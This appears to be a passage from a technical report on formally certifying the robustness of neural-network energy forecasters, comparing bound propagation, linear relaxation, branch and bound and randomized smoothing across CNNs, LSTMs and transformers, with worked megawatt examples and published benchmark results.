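The networks for aircraft parts are the most similar to energy forecasters. They are CNNs that read a window of sensor data and predict a number, a component's remaining life. Seven tools solved every problem, but the robustness problems were fairly easy because only 2 to 16 inputs could change. A load window in which all 168 readings are uncertain would probably leave many more units undecided.

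TinyImageNet has about as many inputs as a single wind map. Its results look encouraging because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these problems, had filtered out ones that plain CROWN could prove. But such tests allow only tiny changes. In a related set of TinyImageNet networks, each pixel can change by 1/255 of the brightness range, or 0.4%. The German wind maps allow changes of 0.5 m/s, which is 2% of the range if the maps span 25 m/s. Tools can process more than 42,500 inputs, as they do for VGGNet-16, but in some of its problems only a single pixel changes.

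Certification can take a long time even for networks trained to make it easy. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of the verifier α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems from six such networks. After 1,000 seconds per problem, 5% of all the problems were still undecided, as were 14% of those from the hardest network.

Competition tools answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the forecast always stays above 5,300 MW. The operator can find a range by repeating the question with new thresholds, halving the uncertainty each time. Six questions narrow a 600 MW gap to less than 10 MW.

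Verifiers also contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one incorrect or unsupported answer for eight of the 13 tools, including one for the winner. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is much harder. The organizers hope eventually to require proofs that other software can verify. Until then, it makes sense to run a second verifier on the most important results. Rounding errors are a smaller worry for forecasts. The competition tolerates output differences of 0.0001 between tools and its reference software, which would be 1 MW on the 10,000 MW scale.

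### Verified networks in power systems

The optimal power flow networks in the table predict the cheapest generator settings for a given pattern of loads. The task is to determine whether small changes in the loads could make the predicted settings violate the grid's physical limits by more than a tolerance. Splitting into cases was essential for these problems. α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 claims, while SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses linear relaxation without splitting, proved 17.

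*Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019) studies classifiers that label a grid's operating state as secure or insecure. One test looks for the largest amount of wind power that a classifier would still label secure. The first solutions had no load and no other generation, which is physically impossible. Adding the power balance equation gave much better bounds. A developer could add limits on hourly jumps to a load forecaster's MILP in the same way. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (2025) applies IBP to a generation scheduling problem that must allow for equipment failures, so it bounds the solution of an optimization problem rather than a forecast.

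Published bound-propagation certificates for operational load or renewable forecasters seem to be very rare, if any exist. The nearest work is probably by Xu and Teng, who studied missing inputs and also used MILP to find the lowest and highest forecasts when each weather input can change by up to ε. They present these as attacks, but an exact minimum also proves that no allowed input gives a lower forecast. Their network is small and uses only weather and calendar data, so their results give little indication of how well the methods would work on a week of load readings or a stack of wind maps.

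### Is the model weak, or the proof?

When the strongest attack found and the proven bound are far apart, either one may be to blame.

In the worked example, suppose PGD is used to lower the forecast, starting from the clean inputs. At those inputs z₂ is zero, and software usually treats the slope of a ReLU at zero as zero. The search therefore lowers both inputs, z₂ stays at zero, and the forecast stops at 5,600 MW. Reaching the true minimum of 5,400 MW requires raising x₂. A random start has an even chance of finding it. Gowal and colleagues show a similar failure on a real network, where 200 steps of PGD from ten random starts couldn't change the classification of a handwritten eight. An exhaustive search found an equally small change that made the network classify it as a two.

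The gap between this attack's result and the IBP bound is 600 MW, with 200 MW due to the weakness of the attack and 400 MW due to the looseness of the bound. With linear relaxation the gap is 300 MW, and most of it comes from the attack. In practice the true minimum is unknown, so the user has to strengthen the attack and tighten the bound in turn to see which result changes.

The tolerance determines whether the gap matters:

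- At 500 MW, the attack's 600 MW shift already breaks the limit. The model is too sensitive for this perturbation set, and a tighter proof can't change that.
- At 1,000 MW, IBP fails with a bound of 1,200 MW, but linear relaxation succeeds with 900 MW. The model was fine and the first proof was weak.
- At 700 MW, the attack stays within the limit and linear relaxation can't prove that the model does. Branch and bound finds a shift of 800 MW, so the model fails after all.

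PGD raised the undefended German wind CNN's RMSE from 5% to 46% of capacity. By the triangle inequality, any valid certificates for that model would have to allow root-mean-square shifts of at least 41% of capacity, so running a verifier on it would be a waste of time. The adversarially trained version had an error of about 8% under attack, so a certified shift of 60% would more likely be due to a weak proof than to a vulnerable model.

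When testing a year of forecasts, it therefore saves time to run the attack first, then IBP and linear relaxation, and to use branch and bound only on windows that remain undecided. If 6% of the 8,760 hourly windows remain, branch and bound must check about 526. With a limit of 100 seconds for each of the two directions, this takes at most about 29 hours.

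## Computing output bounds for recurrent and transformer forecasters

LSTMs and transformers multiply pairs of internal values that both depend on the input readings. In a feedforward ReLU network, one factor in every product is a fixed weight, so everything between the ReLUs is linear. When both factors vary, the graph of their product is a curved surface, which a verifier has to enclose between planes. It has to do this at every time step in an LSTM and for every pair of patches in a transformer.

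### A product of two uncertain values

Suppose a network multiplies q = 2 + r by k = 3 − r, where r is a scaled reading between −1 and 1. The product is 6 + r − r², which ranges from 4 to 6.25.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) knows only that q is between 1 and 3 and k between 2 and 4, so it gives a range of 2 to 12. Linear relaxation does better by using planes. For ranges [q_L, q_U] and [k_L, k_U], two planes always lie on or above the product:

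k_U·q + q_L·k − q_L·k_U and k_L·q + q_U·k − q_U·k_L.

In this example, the two upper planes for the product are 4q + k − 4 and 2q + 3k − 6. In terms of r they become 7 + 3r and 7 − r, with maximums of 10 and 8. Any weighted average of the two planes is also a valid upper bound. Weighting the first by one quarter and the second by three quarters cancels the r terms and gives an upper bound of 7. Both lower planes reduce to 5 + r, so the lower bound is 4, which is the product's true minimum.

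| Method | Range for the product |
|---|---|
| IBP | 2 to 12 |
| One plane on each side | 4 to 10, or 4 to 8 |
| Best mix of planes | 4 to 7 |
| True range | 4 to 6.25 |

GenBaB, a verification method by Shi and colleagues, adjusts this mix by gradient steps to tighten the bound on the network's final output. At the midpoint of the two ranges, each plane's error is a quarter of the product of the ranges' widths. Doubling both widths therefore quadruples the error, so bounds that are useful for small input changes can become useless for moderately larger ones.

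### Inside the LSTM cell

At each time step t, an LSTM cell computes four weighted sums of the current reading and its own previous output hₜ₋₁. Call them F, I, G and O, and write sig(z) for the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which lies between 0 and 1. The cell then updates its memory c and its output h:

cₜ = sig(F)·cₜ₋₁ + sig(I)·tanh(G)

hₜ = sig(O)·tanh(cₜ)

Each memory unit needs three products per time step, so 32 units reading a week of hourly data need about 16,000 products. The surface sig(x)·tanh(y) is neither convex nor concave, and no formula gives the best planes for enclosing it.

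Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, find such planes numerically. For a plane below the surface, their verifier Prover does the following:

1. Compute the ranges of x and y by carrying linear bounds back to the input.
2. Pick 100 random points in the rectangle formed by those ranges.
3. Solve a small linear program for the plane that lies as close as possible to the surface at those points without rising above it at any of them.
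4. Find the largest amount by which the plane exceeds the surface anywhere in the rectangle, and lower the plane by that amount.

Step 4 turns a good guess at the bound into a proven one. The largest excess must occur at a corner, at a turning point along an edge, or at an interior point where both slopes of the difference are zero. Ryou and colleagues derive equations for all these points, so they can check every one.

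As the product example showed, the plane closest to the surface doesn't always give the tightest bound on the final output. Prover therefore fits five planes above the surface and five below, using samples from the whole rectangle and from four triangles within it, and uses gradient descent to find the best mix on each side. In a small example, the proof required a quantity to be positive. Single planes gave a lower bound of −0.11, while the mix raised it to 0.01, which completed the proof.

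A verifier can also bound the sigmoid and the tanh separately, then bound their product the same way as q times k. Chevalier and colleagues derived a formula that gives the intercept of any line tangent to the sigmoid from the line's slope. A verifier can therefore adjust the slope to tighten the final bound while keeping the line tangent to the curve. They tested the method on randomly generated four-layer networks, not on LSTMs.

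### How looseness builds up over time

A recurrent network uses the bounds from one step as the starting point for the next. Suppose it carries two hidden values, a and b, and updates them at each step by

new a = 0.6a − 0.45b, new b = 0.45a + 0.6b.

This shrinks any error in the pair to 75% of its length at each step, so about 0.1% is left after 24 steps. IBP ignores the minus sign and multiplies the width of both ranges by 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.05 at each step, so its ranges are 3.2 times as wide as at the start after 24 steps and about 3,600 times as wide after 168.

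Linear relaxation would be exact for this example because every operation in it is linear. In an LSTM, relaxing each product adds error that passes through all the remaining steps. The output h always stays between −1 and 1, so its bounds can't grow forever, but once they reach those limits, the certificate excludes no output the cell could produce.

Ryou and colleagues tested Prover on images of handwritten digits, which they cut into strips and fed one at a time to an LSTM with 32 hidden units. Every pixel could change by up to 1% of the brightness range. Prover certified 91% of the correctly classified images with four strips per image, but only 63% with seven. When only one strip could change, the certified limit on that change was smallest for the earliest strips, whose errors pass through the most steps.

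The longest sequences tested with Prover came from recordings of spoken digits and averaged about 15 steps. Using single planes, Prover certified 86% of the recordings, but only against changes to each sample of up to about 0.003% of the loudest sample. For a load of 8,000 MW, the equivalent change would be about a quarter of a megawatt.

On the seven-strip LSTM, the newer tool GenBaB certified 84 of the 98 images for which Shi and colleagues found no successful attack with PGD, while Prover certified 63. Most of the improvement came from better linear bounds, which certified 82 images without splitting into cases.

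### Splitting only the units that matter

In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) reduce the build-up of error by splitting a few hidden units into cases. A unit is a candidate if its input range includes zero, because the linear bounds are usually loosest there. The method ranks the candidates by how strongly they influence the output, keeps the top five, and splits the earliest first because an early split also tightens the bounds at every later step.

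Splitting a ReLU's input range at zero makes the function exactly linear on each half. Zero isn't always the best place to split a sigmoid or tanh, so the version for LSTMs splits at the point that leaves the least area between the bounding lines.

Lin and Hong tested the method on images cut into sequences and on the pen strokes of handwritten digits, using 50 samples per dataset. They raised the allowed change in steps of 0.001 until the ordinary bounds failed to give a proof, then checked whether splitting could give one. The table shows how often splitting succeeded for ReLU networks with 32 hidden units and for LSTMs with eight.

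| Network and data | Steps | Proofs rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent, photographs | 8 | 33 of 47 |
| Plain recurrent, photographs | 32 | 17 of 50 |
| Plain recurrent, pen strokes | 30 | 24 of 50 |
| Plain recurrent, pen strokes | 45 | 11 of 50 |
| LSTM, digit images | 2 | 38 of 49 |
| LSTM, digit images | 7 | 15 of 50 |

A high rescue rate may correspond to a small gain in radius, because a rescued proof shows only that the certified limit rose by at least one step of 0.001. The decline with sequence length is clearer. Five splits remove much of the error from a short sequence but little from a long one.

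### One constant for every window

One can look for a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of output change to input change, instead of bounding each window separately. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (Hamelbeck and Schiffer, 2025) does this for plain recurrent networks that use tanh.

Their method, RNN-SDP, compares two runs of the same network on different inputs. The slope of tanh is always between 0 and 1, so if two runs differ by some amount before a tanh, they differ by no more than that after it, and in the same direction. Hamelbeck and Schiffer write this as a quadratic inequality for every unit at every step. Semidefinite programming, a kind of optimization in which the unknowns form a matrix, then finds the smallest L for which these inequalities prove that

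change in output ≤ L · change in input.

They trained 100 networks to predict the water levels in a simulated three-tank system from the inflows. The proven L was less than 1% above the largest ratio a gradient search could find for one-step sequences, and about 30% above it for long sequences of up to 100 steps. This is far better than the growth by a factor of thousands in the IBP example, and one calculation covers every possible input window.

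The good result depends on a training penalty that Hamelbeck and Schiffer added to keep the recurrent weights from stretching any hidden state, so old errors had to fade. Without such a condition, L could grow without limit as the sequence gets longer. The method doesn't cover LSTMs, whose gates multiply changing values.

The Euclidean form of the guarantee is a further drawback for an energy forecaster. A simple forecast might average past hourly loads, with weights that fall by 10% for each hour further back. If every reading can be wrong by up to 40 MW, the forecast can move by at most 40 MW. Its Lipschitz constant is about 0.23, and the Euclidean radius that covers all these changes over a week is 518 MW, as computed earlier. Multiplying them gives a bound of 119 MW, three times the true worst case, even though the Lipschitz constant is exact.

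### Why attention is hard to bound

For each patch of the input window, a transformer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares patch i with patch j by multiplying the query of i with the key of j, entry by entry, and adding up the results to get a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

weight of patch j = exp(score j) / Σ exp(score k).

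The output for patch i is the average of all the value vectors, weighted by the attention weights for patch i. Queries, keys, weights and values all depend on the readings, so attention multiplies uncertain quantities in two places, first in the dot products of queries and keys and then in the products of weights and value vectors.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, start from the two planes that lie above each product. Taking the lower plane at each point would give a tighter bound, but that bound has a crease, and carrying all the creases through the network would take exponential time. They therefore write the creased bound with a ReLU, using min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b), and apply the usual linear bounds to the ReLU. Replacing the ReLU with a line below it gives a mix of the two planes, much like the one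 in GenBaB.

They report clear gains on most of 1,400 verification tasks, all with models that classify the sentiment of a text. They compare against an older method that always uses the same plane, so the results don't show an advantage over GenBaB.

Softmax causes a different problem, because IBP bounds each weight separately without requiring the weights to add up to 1. Suppose a forecaster averages three patches with values of 5,000, 6,000 and 8,000 MW. All three scores are zero, so the average is 6,333 MW. If each score can vary by 0.5, each weight lies between 0.16 and 0.58, and IBP gives a range of 2,950 to 10,950 MW. Much of that range is impossible, because an average can't fall outside the values being averaged.

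The exact range is easy to find when the values are fixed. Raising one patch's score always moves the average towards that patch's value, so the average reaches its extremes when each score is at its minimum or maximum. Checking the eight combinations gives 5,850 to 6,940 MW, a range about one seventh as wide.

*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) adds exact optimization of the softmax to linear relaxation. On some small attention blocks, it certified 62.5% of cases in less than 0.1 seconds each, compared with 50% in about five minutes each for branch and bound with a ten-minute limit. The advantage is greatest where attention causes most of the looseness in the bounds. On a block that also contained other layers, adjusting the slopes of the linear bounds worked better at the smaller perturbation size.

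Transformers also normalize each patch's vector inside the network, usually by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so the verifier has to bound squares, a square root and a division. If the lower bound on the standard deviation is close to zero, the bounds on the result of the division become very wide.

### What depth has been certified

Shi and colleagues ran GenBaB on small image transformers with one or two layers, and on two LSTMs that read each photograph in four steps. Each pixel could change by up to 0.4% of the brightness range. They first removed images that simple linear relaxation could certify or that PGD could break, so the table covers only the harder cases. The last column gives the number of images that remained. The specialized tool is Prover for the LSTMs and DeepT for the transformers.

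| Network | Specialized tool | Linear relaxation with adjusted slopes | GenBaB | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 32 units | 8 | 16 | 20 | 100 |
| LSTM, 64 units | 3 | 9 | 14 | 100 |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 0 | 1 | 49 | 67 |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 6 heads | 1 | 3 | 72 | 92 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 3 heads | 0 | 11 | 65 | 72 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 1 | 7 | 56 | 69 |

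Splitting into cases helped the transformers a lot but the LSTMs only a little. Most of the benefit came from splitting the transformers' ReLUs. When Shi and colleagues split only the ReLUs, they still certified 47, 70, 63 and 55 images. An LSTM has no ReLUs, and no split makes its products or its sigmoid and tanh functions exactly linear.

All six networks were adversarially trained. According to Shi and colleagues, ordinary networks can be formally verified only if the allowed changes are much smaller. Even 0.4% is small for energy data. A cap of 40 MW would be 1.3% of the range of the Swiss load described earlier, about three times as much as 0.4%.

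### Patches and windows that set their own scale

Forecasting transformers differ from these image models in ways that affect the proof. Patching mostly helps because it leaves fewer pairs to compare. The forecaster described in the first section groups 160 readings into 20 patches, which reduces the number of pairs from 25,600 to 400. But each patch vector depends on eight readings, which may all be wrong in the same direction. This can widen the ranges of the queries and keys, and the error in their product grows with the width of both ranges.

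Many forecasting transformers also rescale every input window by its own mean m and standard deviation s. The network g reads z = (x − m)/s, and the software converts its output back to megawatts:

forecast = m + s · g(z).

Changing a single reading therefore changes m and s, which changes the scaled value of every other reading. In a window of 168 readings with a standard deviation of 800 MW, an error of 518 MW in one reading equal to m moves m by only 3 MW and s by only 1 MW. But each patch now depends on the whole window, so the verifier has to track 168 inputs per patch instead of eight.

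Small errors in all the readings matter more. If each can be wrong by 40 MW, m can move by up to 40 MW and s stays between 760 and 840 MW. A reading 1,600 MW above the mean has a scaled value of 2, which could vary between 1.95 and 2.05 with fixed scaling, while IBP gives 1.81 to 2.21 with per-window scaling. Part of this widening is real, because an attacker can shrink s by pulling the other readings towards the mean. If the readings follow a normal distribution, the true range is about 1.87 to 2.13.

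Flat windows are the worst case. If a wind farm's output varies by only 50 MW during a calm spell, a 40 MW cap allows s to fall to 10 MW, which makes the scaled values five times as large. For a solar farm at night, s is zero, and only the small constant that software adds to the divisor keeps the result finite.

Per-window scaling also limits how tight any certified bound can be. If every reading rises by 40 MW, m rises by 40 MW while s and z stay the same, so the forecast rises by exactly 40 MW. If the allowed perturbations include this shift, the worst-case change in the forecast is at least 40 MW, however the model is trained.

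Some workarounds are simple:

- Using a fixed mean and standard deviation from the training data makes the scaling linear, though the model may then adapt less well when load levels drift.
- A minimum value for s limits the damage in flat windows.
- The verifier can split the range of s, for example into eight slices of 10 MW, and bound the forecast in each. The mean is already linear in the readings, so within a slice the scaling is nearly linear too.

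The slicing idea follows from the formulas, but it seems to be untested on forecasters. With any method, the certificate has to start from the raw readings. If separate software does the scaling and the verifier is applied only to g, the proof covers small changes in the scaled values, not in the megawatt readings that an attacker can alter.

### Which models can be certified

Published tests suggest the limits of computing output bounds for each kind of model. None of them uses an energy forecaster, and all the models in the table are classifiers except the CNNs for aircraft parts and the water-tank networks.

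| Model | Largest relevant test | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 400–800 inputs, 2–16 of them alterable | Every claim proved or refuted | Limit of about 350 s per claim |
| Plain recurrent network | 100 steps | Bound about 30% above the worst case found | One calculation per model and length |
| LSTM | 7 steps, all inputs alterable | 84 of 98 certified | Limit of 300 s per image |
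| Transformer | 2 layers | 56 of 69 and 65 of 72 harder cases certified | Limit of 300 s per image |

A forecaster is easier to check than a classifier in that each forecast hour needs only an upper and a lower limit, whereas certifying an image with ten possible labels requires comparing the correct label with nine others. But a forecaster's bounds have to be narrow in megawatts, while a classifier's can be very loose as long as the correct label stays ahead. A success rate of 84 out of 98 is therefore little evidence of how useful the bounds would be for a forecaster.

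For an LSTM, the tightness of the output bounds depends more on the number of steps since the first altered reading than on the length of the window. If an attacker can alter only the last six hours of a 168-hour window, the first 162 steps are exact and the bounds loosen only over the last six. This advantage shrinks as the window moves forward, because the altered readings are then further back in it and the bounds loosen over more steps.

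The wind-farm LSTM of Heinrich and colleagues looks like a good candidate for the same reason, because only its eight wind speeds can change. With so few inputs, the verifier could also split the input ranges. Cutting each range into three gives 6,561 boxes, and the bounds for each box should be much tighter. The allowed change is 0.15 standard deviations per wind speed, so some splitting would probably be necessary.

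Randomized smoothing is the only practical way to compute output bounds when the operator can't see the model's weights, as with a commercial forecasting service. For now, it is probably also the only practical option for large pretrained transformers with many layers, and for LSTMs that read a week of hourly data in which an attacker could have altered every value. The operator should add the noise to the raw readings, before any per-window scaling, so that an attacker can't influence the noise level.

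Smoothing bounds also loosen over long windows, as shown earlier, so an operator who needs a tight guarantee may do better with a small CNN.

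## Guarantees that cover a whole forecast window

Most of the certificates so far bound the forecast for a single hour, but an operator schedules a whole day. The operator therefore needs bounds on all 24 hourly forecasts at once, the day's total energy, the daily peak, and the ramp, which is the change from one hour to the next. The peak determines how many power stations must run, and the ramp determines how quickly they must be able to raise their output.

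### All 24 hours at once

With bound propagation, this takes no extra work. Each hourly range is a proof for every allowed input, so all 24 ranges hold together.

With randomized smoothing, each certificate can be wrong with probability up to α. If α is 0.001 for every hour, at least one of the 24 hourly certificates could be wrong on up to 2.4% of days. Using α/24 for each hour keeps the probability that any of them is wrong to at most α. This holds even if the failures are correlated, because the probability of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the individual probabilities.

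The split changes little, because α affects only the margin for a finite number of runs. In the earlier example with a spread of 3% of capacity and 1,000 runs, the limit at R = σ moves from about the 880th sorted output to about the 889th, which raises the certified shift from 3.5% to 3.7% of capacity. At R = 2.6σ, the minimum number of runs rises from about 1,630 to 2,310. All the hours can share the same runs.

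Figueiredo and colleagues avoid splitting α by certifying the whole output vector. The operator picks a range for each hour and estimates how often all 24 outputs of a noisy run fall inside their ranges. But a single hour outside its range puts the whole run outside. At R = σ, more than 84% of runs must lie inside before trimmed averaging can guarantee much. With the same 3% spread, each hour's range must be about ±4% of capacity if the outputs move together and ±8% if they move independently, so splitting α looks better in this example.

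### Ramp, total and peak

Suppose a forecaster uses the latest load reading a, yesterday's load b and the temperature T for two successive hours:

first hour = 0.8a + 0.2b + 50(T − 20)

second hour = 0.7a + 0.3b + 60(T − 20) + 400

With a = 8,000 MW, b = 7,500 MW and T = 22 °C, the forecasts are 8,000 and 8,370 MW, a ramp of 370 MW. If each load can be wrong by up to 50 MW and the temperature by up to 0.5 °C, the first forecast can move by up to 40 + 10 + 25 = 75 MW and the second by up to 35 + 15 + 30 = 80 MW.

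Subtracting the two separate ranges puts the ramp anywhere between 215 and 525 MW. But a ramp of 525 MW would require the same reading a to be 50 MW too low for the first hour and 50 MW too high for the second. Subtracting the formulas first removes such contradictions:

ramp = −0.1a + 0.1b + 10(T − 20) + 400.

The ramp can change by at most 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 MW in either direction, so it stays between 355 and 385 MW. That range is 30 MW wide instead of 310 MW.

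Here, adding the separate hourly ranges gives the exact range for the total. The sum of the two forecasts can move by up to 155 MW, or 75 + 80, because each input pushes both hours in the same direction. If a false reading raised some hours and lowered others, adding the separate ranges would give too wide a range for the total.

An extra linear layer at the end of the neural network can compute the ramp, using weights of −1 and 1, or the total, using a weight of 1 for every hour. Linear relaxation and MILP account for the inputs that the hourly forecasts share. Interval bound propagation doesn't, because for a ramp it just subtracts one hour's range from the other's in the new layer. The developer should multiply the new weights into the network's last weight matrix, which at least captures the cancellation in that layer.

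The highest possible peak is the highest of the 24 upper limits. The lowest possible peak is harder to find. Suppose a false reading moves load between two hours, making the forecasts 8,000 + d and 8,000 − d, with d anywhere from −200 to 200 MW. Each forecast can fall to 7,800 MW, but not both at once, so the peak never falls below 8,000 MW. This lower limit matters most to an operator worried about a shortage. The network can compute the peak with the ReLU formula for max pooling, using 23 extra units, and the verifier can then bound it directly.

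For smoothing, the software computes the ramp, total or peak within each noisy run and applies the median bound to those values. If neighbouring hours each have a spread of 3% of capacity and their correlation is 0.95, the ramp between them has a spread of 0.95%. At R = σ, the ramp's certified shift is also 0.95%, compared with 6% from adding the two hourly limits.

The median of the ramps usually differs from the difference between the hourly medians, so the certified ramp is a separate forecast that may not quite match the hourly ones. The mean ramp does equal the difference between the hourly means, but bounds on means are looser. Certifying 24 hours, 23 ramps, the total and the peak involves 49 claims, so each gets α/49.

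### One false reading in 168 forecasts

A forecaster that runs every hour on a week of hourly data uses each reading 168 times. A certificate for one forecast does not cover the following windows. If the operator certifies every forecast against the same per-reading caps, adding up the 168 certified shifts gives a valid limit for the week. This limit is usually loose, because each certificate is calculated as if the attacker could choose all the false readings again.

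A linear forecaster gives weight wₖ to the reading from k hours ago. A reading that is wrong by 50 MW therefore shifts successive forecasts by 50|w₁|, 50|w₂| and so on, for a total of 50 · Σ|wₖ|. This equals the worst shift in a single forecast when all 168 readings are wrong by 50 MW. If the weights are positive and add up to 1, the total shift is 50 MWh spread over the week. A neural network may respond more strongly at some hours than others, and a certificate for one window doesn't rule out large shifts in the other 167.

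Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, limit the average damage over a stream of any length. They score the model's performance at each step from 0 to 1 and add Gaussian noise to its inputs, with only one noisy run per step. If the average change per reading is at most ε, the average expected score changes by at most

w · erf(ε / (2√2 · σ)),

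where w is the window length and erf is the Gauss error function. The attacker may concentrate the changes at critical moments. In a more general version, the attacker may also alter the same reading differently in each window.

To apply this to load, one could define the score as 1 minus the error divided by 3,000 MW, with that ratio capped at 1. If one reading a week is off by 50 MW, the average change is 0.3 MW per reading. With σ at 200 MW, the formula then allows the score to fall by about 0.1. That is an average extra error of 300 MW, a thousand times the 0.3 MW that the linear forecaster would have. The formula is so loose because it has to hold for any model.

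If every reading is wrong by 40 MW, the formula gives a limit far above 1, which is useless. The ordinary smoothing bound for a mean, applied to each window, still gives 81%. The streaming result therefore helps mainly against attackers who change few readings.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on human activity recognition and spoken keywords, where shorter windows gave stronger certificates. They also point out that earlier guarantees for models that depend on the entire stream weaken as the stream grows. This could be a problem for recurrent forecasters that carry their hidden state from one forecast to the next without resetting it.

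A useful limit on a week's errors would need three additions:

- a perturbation set for the whole altered series, in which each reading has only one false value;
- a verifier run on 168 copies of the forecaster, which read overlapping windows of the same 335 readings and feed a final layer that adds up the absolute shifts;
- the clean errors for the week, which nobody knows in advance.

The combined network would be large, but linear relaxation might handle it if the CNN is small. Replacing raw readings with checked meter data after a day would also help, because a false reading would then affect 24 forecasts instead of 168.

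### Forecasts that become inputs

Some models forecast one hour at a time and use each forecast as an input for the next, so the error from one false reading can carry into every later forecast.

Yoon and colleagues study how forecasts change when a new and possibly false reading arrives after a forecast has gone out. They want the new forecasts to stay close to the old ones for the hours that both cover. They measure the perturbation as the distance between the new reading and the model's earlier forecast for that hour, so a true reading that the model failed to predict also counts as a perturbation.

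Their method adds no noise to the older readings. At each future step it adds noise to the new reading and to all the forecasts made so far, runs the model many times, and passes the mean on to the next step. They prove that the forecast for each later hour shifts by at most a constant times the size of the perturbation.

The bound grows with each forecast hour because the constants multiply from step to step. If each hour's forecast can move by at most C times the Euclidean change in the values before it, the proof limits the shift in the j-th hour to C(1 + C)ʲ⁻¹ times the perturbation. With C = 0.5, the limit for the 24th hour is about 5,600 times the perturbation.

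Much of that growth is avoidable. The proof adds the sizes of the old and new changes, but the two are at right angles, so Pythagoras's theorem gives a limit of C(1 + C²)^((j−1)/2), or about 6.5 for the 24th hour. Under this limit, a reading that is wrong by 100 MW could still move the forecast for that hour by about 650 MW. The guarantee also treats each hour separately, so it doesn't directly limit the ramp or the peak.

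The table shows their results for DeepAR on electricity data. Each figure is the total difference between old and new forecasts, as a share of the old ones.

| New reading | Ordinary | Smoothed over future steps | Noise in training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.017 | 0.044 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| One tenth of the true value | 0.065 | 0.078 | 0.034 | 0.039 |
| Twice the true value | 0.088 | 0.087 | 0.037 | 0.041 |
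| Five times the true value | 0.295 | 0.246 | 0.136 | 0.134 |
| Ten times the true value | 0.435 | 0.379 | 0.291 | 0.276 |

Smoothing the ordinary model clearly helped only when the reading was so wrong that a simple range check would have caught it. It also made the forecasts change more when the new reading was true. Training with noise worked much better. Smoothing helped more on exchange rates, where it cut the change after a doubled reading from 0.150 to 0.101. None of these figures measure accuracy, and a model that ignored every new reading would get the best possible score, zero.

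### State-space forecasters and the closed loop

A state-space model also carries a hidden state from hour to hour, but it updates the state by multiplying it by a fixed matrix and adding a multiple of the new input. Anand and Pappas study one such model, Spacetime. Its encoder processes the input window, and its decoder produces the forecast, predicts its own next inputs and feeds them back to itself. They prove that, on clean data, the decoder alone can reproduce the Kalman predictor, the most accurate linear one-step forecast for certain series driven by their own past and random noise.

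The robustness analysis uses a version of the model with one encoder layer, one decoder layer and no nonlinear parts, so the whole forecast is a matrix H times the input window. If the window changes by a Euclidean length of at most R, the forecast vector changes by at most sR, where s is the largest singular value of H. Some input change reaches this limit.

This covers all the hours together. The forecast for any single hour changes by at most sR, any ramp by at most √2 · sR, and the 24-hour total by at most √24 · sR. As in the two-hour example, computing the worst case for each quantity directly from H gives a tighter limit.

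H contains repeated products of three matrices, and any of them can make the bound grow exponentially if it is unstable, meaning that it has an eigenvalue larger than 1 in absolute value:

- The encoder's matrix and the decoder's matrix without feedback appear more often as the input window gets longer.
- The decoder's matrix with feedback, called the closed loop, appears more often as the forecast horizon gets longer.

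A stable closed loop prevents exponential growth over the horizon, but a long input window also requires the other two matrices to be stable.

Their experiments, on small linear models trained on a noisy sine wave, add little support. Error under attack rose with both input length and horizon. But the models used to test input length had stable encoders, with largest eigenvalues between 0.87 and 0.93, so an unstable encoder can't explain the rise with input length. In the horizon test, the closed loop's largest eigenvalue was between 0.998 and 1.003, too close to 1 for exponential growth to show.

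### Training against attacks that avoid an alarm

Anand and Pappas also apply adversarial training to the full model. They first train it on clean data, then fine-tune it on windows altered by attacks that avoid setting off an alarm.

They try two alarms. The first uses a small CNN to compress the window to two numbers and rebuild it. This alarm goes off when the rebuilt window differs too much from the original, and it gives four to five false alarms a month. The second goes off when forecast errors are too large and gives two to three false alarms a year. A third version uses ordinary attacks with a limit on the input changes. The table gives results in kW for one electricity customer, from 50 test windows.

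| Training | Clean MAE | Euclidean size of attack | Attacked MAE | Attacked MAE per unit of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.18 | – | – | – |
| CNN alarm | 46.36 | 634 | 224.86 | 0.35 |
| Forecast-error alarm | 46.20 | 236 | 107.87 | 0.46 |
| Limit on input changes | 46.35 | 397 | 153.91 | 0.39 |

They conclude that training with the CNN alarm makes a model about 10% more robust than training with a limit on input changes, because 0.35 is lower than 0.39. But each model faced attacks of a different size, and the ratio falls steadily as the attacks get larger. The ranking may therefore show only that large attacks do less damage per unit. The table also has no attacked error for the ordinary model, so it can't show whether any of the training helped. A fair test would run the same attacks on all four models.

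Results on three public datasets from the Monash forecasting archive do include that comparison. All the columns except the last use the CNN alarm.

| Data (MAE) | Clean, ordinary | Attacked, ordinary | Clean, trained | Attacked, trained | Rescaled window, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121 | 0.0692 | 0.0127 | 0.0655 | 0.2607 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 12.06 | 7.35 | 10.10 | 12.43 |
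| US births | 379.1 | 380.3 | 366.1 | 367.2 | 922.4 |

On traffic, training lowered the attacked error by 5% and raised the clean error by 6%. On river flow, both errors fell, but the attack added 2.75 to the clean error after training, up from 1.44 before. The attack hardly affected the births forecasts even before training. Most of the improvement on river flow and births therefore comes from better accuracy on clean data.

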